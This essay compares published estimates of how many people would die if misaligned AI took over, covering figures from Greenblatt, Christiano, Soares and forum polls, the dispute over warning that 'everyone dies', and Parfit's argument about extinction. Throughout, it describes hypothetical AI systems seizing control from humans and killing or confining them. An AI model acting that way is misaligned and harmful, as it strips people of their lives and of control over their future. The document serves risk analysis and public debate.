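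This argument counts more against billions of people surviving than against a few thousand surviving. The writer gives a 29 per cent chance of "outright extinction or a tiny fraction of humans" kept in zoo-like conditions, without dividing it between the two outcomes. The writer also gives an 8 per cent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

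The airliner comparison is limited because one impact decides the fate of everyone on a plane, whereas people are spread across a planet and an AI could stop killing once it was secure. In an earlier discussion, another participant's estimate of the death toll from wars, deliberate massacres and environmental damage centred on about a billion. For comparison, a war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million.

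### How other estimates compare

Christiano estimated in 2023 that an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths. Greenblatt's figure is also 50 per cent, but it is the average share of people who die. If half of takeovers killed three billion people and the other half killed nobody, Christiano's estimate would be right, but fewer than 20 per cent of people would die on average.

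Soares expects a much worse outcome, though he usually doesn't put a number on it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls universal death "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Soares and Yudkowsky helped to write, calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Both statements are about what happens if someone builds such an AI, so they combine the chance that it takes over with the chance that it then kills everyone.

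The writer who made the airliner comparison also gives a figure conditional on takeover, of about 89 per cent expected deaths. One way to reach it is to count all the cases in which AI kills more than 1 per cent of people as takeovers, count no others, and assume that half of humanity dies in the middle group:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

This estimate leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If they made up even 10 of the 63 percentage points in the mildest group, the expected share of people killed would fall to 70 per cent. Greenblatt's average includes them, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

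In December 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, hosted *Quick polls on AGI doom*. The polls asked about outcomes if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human can. Twelve people answered the question about mass loss of life, and their median probability was 15 per cent. The median for humans losing control without mass deaths was also 15 per cent. If both outcomes always involved a takeover, about half of takeovers would cause mass deaths, but 12 volunteers are far too few to tell us much.

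In another poll, people picked the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options included an AGI that keeps about a thousand humans in a space station forever, one that saves a thousand in a bunker until they can repopulate the Earth, and one that freezes people until the planet recovers. A commenter objected that such outcomes are unstable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. The polls' creator answered that humans have spared many species that are slightly in their way.

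Some recent estimates of extinction risk don't assume that AI takes over, or even that anyone builds AGI. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt guessed, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would require a 40 per cent chance of takeover within the decade.

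| Whose estimate | What it assumes | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A misaligned takeover | Average share of people who die, including by unwanted upload | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A misaligned takeover | Extinction within 300 years | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2023, revised | A misaligned takeover | More than 99% killed | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | An AI takeover | Billions of deaths | About 50% |
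| The writer who compared AI to airliner accidents | A takeover, probably not a bloodless one | Average share of people who die | About 89% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds smarter-than-human AI | Everyone dies | "Overwhelmingly" likely |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Someone builds AGI | Mass loss of life | 15% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Nothing | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |

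In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) set starting probabilities for an AI takeover and AI-caused extinction using types of past event they might resemble. The expected degree of AI control over the world came out far above the probability of extinction, which suggests that humans are much more likely to lose control than to die out. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and warns that it depends on subjective choices.

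### Christiano's warning in 2026

The estimates that assume a takeover are more pressing now that Christiano thinks one could happen very soon. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but still considered the risk exceptionally high. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

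Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. His view is consistent with both of Greenblatt's main causes of death, but he gave no new figure for how many people would survive.

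He did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and Gibbs (2026) used the remark as the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Wells's subheading makes the stronger claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". That doesn't follow, because the most likely of many possible causes can have a probability well below 50 per cent. If a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of happening and kills half of humanity on average, each person has a 25 per cent chance of dying in it. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada, at roughly a quarter of deaths. If AI killed a quarter of people first, cancer would kill about 19 per cent of everyone, so AI would be the most likely cause of death even though most people would die of something else.

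### Whether the number should change what people do

Greenblatt thinks the disagreement over numbers should change few decisions. In his view, someone who moved from expecting 25 per cent of people to die in a takeover to expecting 90 per cent should probably act much as before. Either way, humans would lose control of their future, and that future would probably be much worse.

We can test this by supposing that people cared only about lives. Imagine that AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over, that a pause in development would remove this risk, and that AI would otherwise end all death at once. About 60 million people die each year, so the pause would need to save more than 60 million lives for every year it lasted. If a takeover killed 25 per cent of people, a pause of up to about seven years would be worthwhile:

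0.20 × 0.25 × 8 billion ÷ 60 million ≈ 7 years

If it killed 90 per cent, the limit would be 24 years. The policies differ, but both are long pauses, and doubts about whether AI could end death so quickly would change the answer at least as much.

The number of deaths matters more for precautions that could save people without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt notes that some measures might reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if an AI eventually succeeded. These measures would achieve little if the AI then killed everyone, but could save billions of lives if it spared the survivors.

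Christiano gave two reasons in 2023 for not having thought much about the exact probability of billions of deaths. He considered the risk unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and he cared a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation as well as whether people die.

Soares puts even more weight on the wider future. He said he had spent little time on what exactly would become of humans, because it mattered so little compared with what happens to the rest of the universe. One participant in a later discussion supported this by arguing that if humans kept one star out of about 10²³, they would have lost nearly everything, and that star would barely change the total. Another participant felt very differently about the Earth exploding than about all the stars exploding, and wasn't confident enough about morality to dismiss that difference. The first agreed there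 was some difference but still found the argument from arithmetic strong.

### The dispute over saying that everyone dies

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, thought Soares was overlooking what other people care about. He replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society are killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die. Shulman argued that if this claim was false, it would frighten people about AI by misleading them about what they cared about most.

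Shulman was particularly concerned because the claim was convenient for Soares, who mainly wanted to protect the wider future but might persuade people to help by telling them they would die. Shulman thought this made it important to check that Soares believed the claim for good reasons. He compared the situation to climate activism, where campaigners shouldn't say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

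Soares denied misleading anyone. His post was about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans, and he added a note at the top to make this clearer. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would live on in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. As for stranger possibilities, such as aliens who restore the dead, he pointed out that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

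Soares also doubted Shulman's claim about what people want. Many people say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their families, but Soares guessed they would change their minds if they thought about it more.

Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar point with an analogy to a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed, and that possibility is no reason to soften the warning not to drink.

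The comparison works well if an AI keeps only a remnant. If it kept 10,000 people, someone alive today would have a one in 800,000 chance of being among them, so "you'll die" would be a fair warning to almost anyone. The comparison works much less well if Greenblatt is right, because a warning that everyone will die would then be wrong for about half of the people who hear it, and many of the survivors might live fairly ordinary lives.

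Participants in a later discussion disagreed about whether this difference matters to the public. One thought most people would see no difference between everyone dying and a few humans surviving as brain scans, perhaps suffering terribly. Another replied that some people picture human minds on a hard drive, while others picture most of humanity living on Earth under AI surveillance. This participant thought most people would find the first much more alarming, even if a philosopher concerned with the whole universe saw little difference.

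Another objection was practical. An organisation that says misaligned AI will kill literally everyone needs a good answer for the reasonable people who will ask whether that is true. One participant thought Yudkowsky and Soares's institute had not seriously answered the strongest objections, and that potential allies would have to distance themselves from it. Greenblatt hoped people wouldn't need to believe everyone would die before they worried about AI, because he thought a takeover was obviously terrible either way.

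In another exchange, one writer suggested that saying everyone would die might be an acceptable simplification, since the full picture included simulations, trade and outcomes worse than death. Christiano objected because the claim was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He thought that losing the future with a 50 per cent chance of dying was about 70 per cent as alarming as losing it with a 90 per cent chance. This puzzled the writer, since a 90 per cent risk of death is almost twice as large as a 50 per cent risk. A third participant suggested that people might work harder against a 50 per cent risk, because at 90 per cent they would feel helpless.

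If Christiano is right that a more accurate number is nearly as alarming, campaigners lose little by using it, and they keep the trust of people who later hear the counterarguments.

### Ninety-nine per cent or everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent nearly all of human history.

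In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in the United States and Britain to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people considered extinction the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter of those who saw the basic version of the question thought the difference between 80 per cent and everyone dying was greater than that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying.

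The answers changed with the question. Nearly half chose the second difference when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the victims were zebras. About half chose it when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, and roughly three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise enjoy a wonderful future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

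Shulman is right that most people respond first to the deaths, and the forum polls support this. About 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered the question about doom did not think losing control to AI was enough to count as doom, although many people on that forum care a great deal about the distant future. Soares is right that people can put more weight on the distant future when asked to consider it, though many in the experiments still did not.

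But by Parfit's argument, the few people an AI kept alive would matter much less than the survivors of a nuclear war. His 1 per cent matter so much because they could rebuild. If an AI held the population at 10,000 for a billion years, only one person would live for every 800,000 who would have lived if eight billion had kept the Earth, and those people might never control anything beyond their habitat. A thousand people in a bunker who later repopulated the Earth would preserve much more of what Parfit valued than a thousand who stayed in a space station forever, even if the AI had killed the same number of people in both cases.
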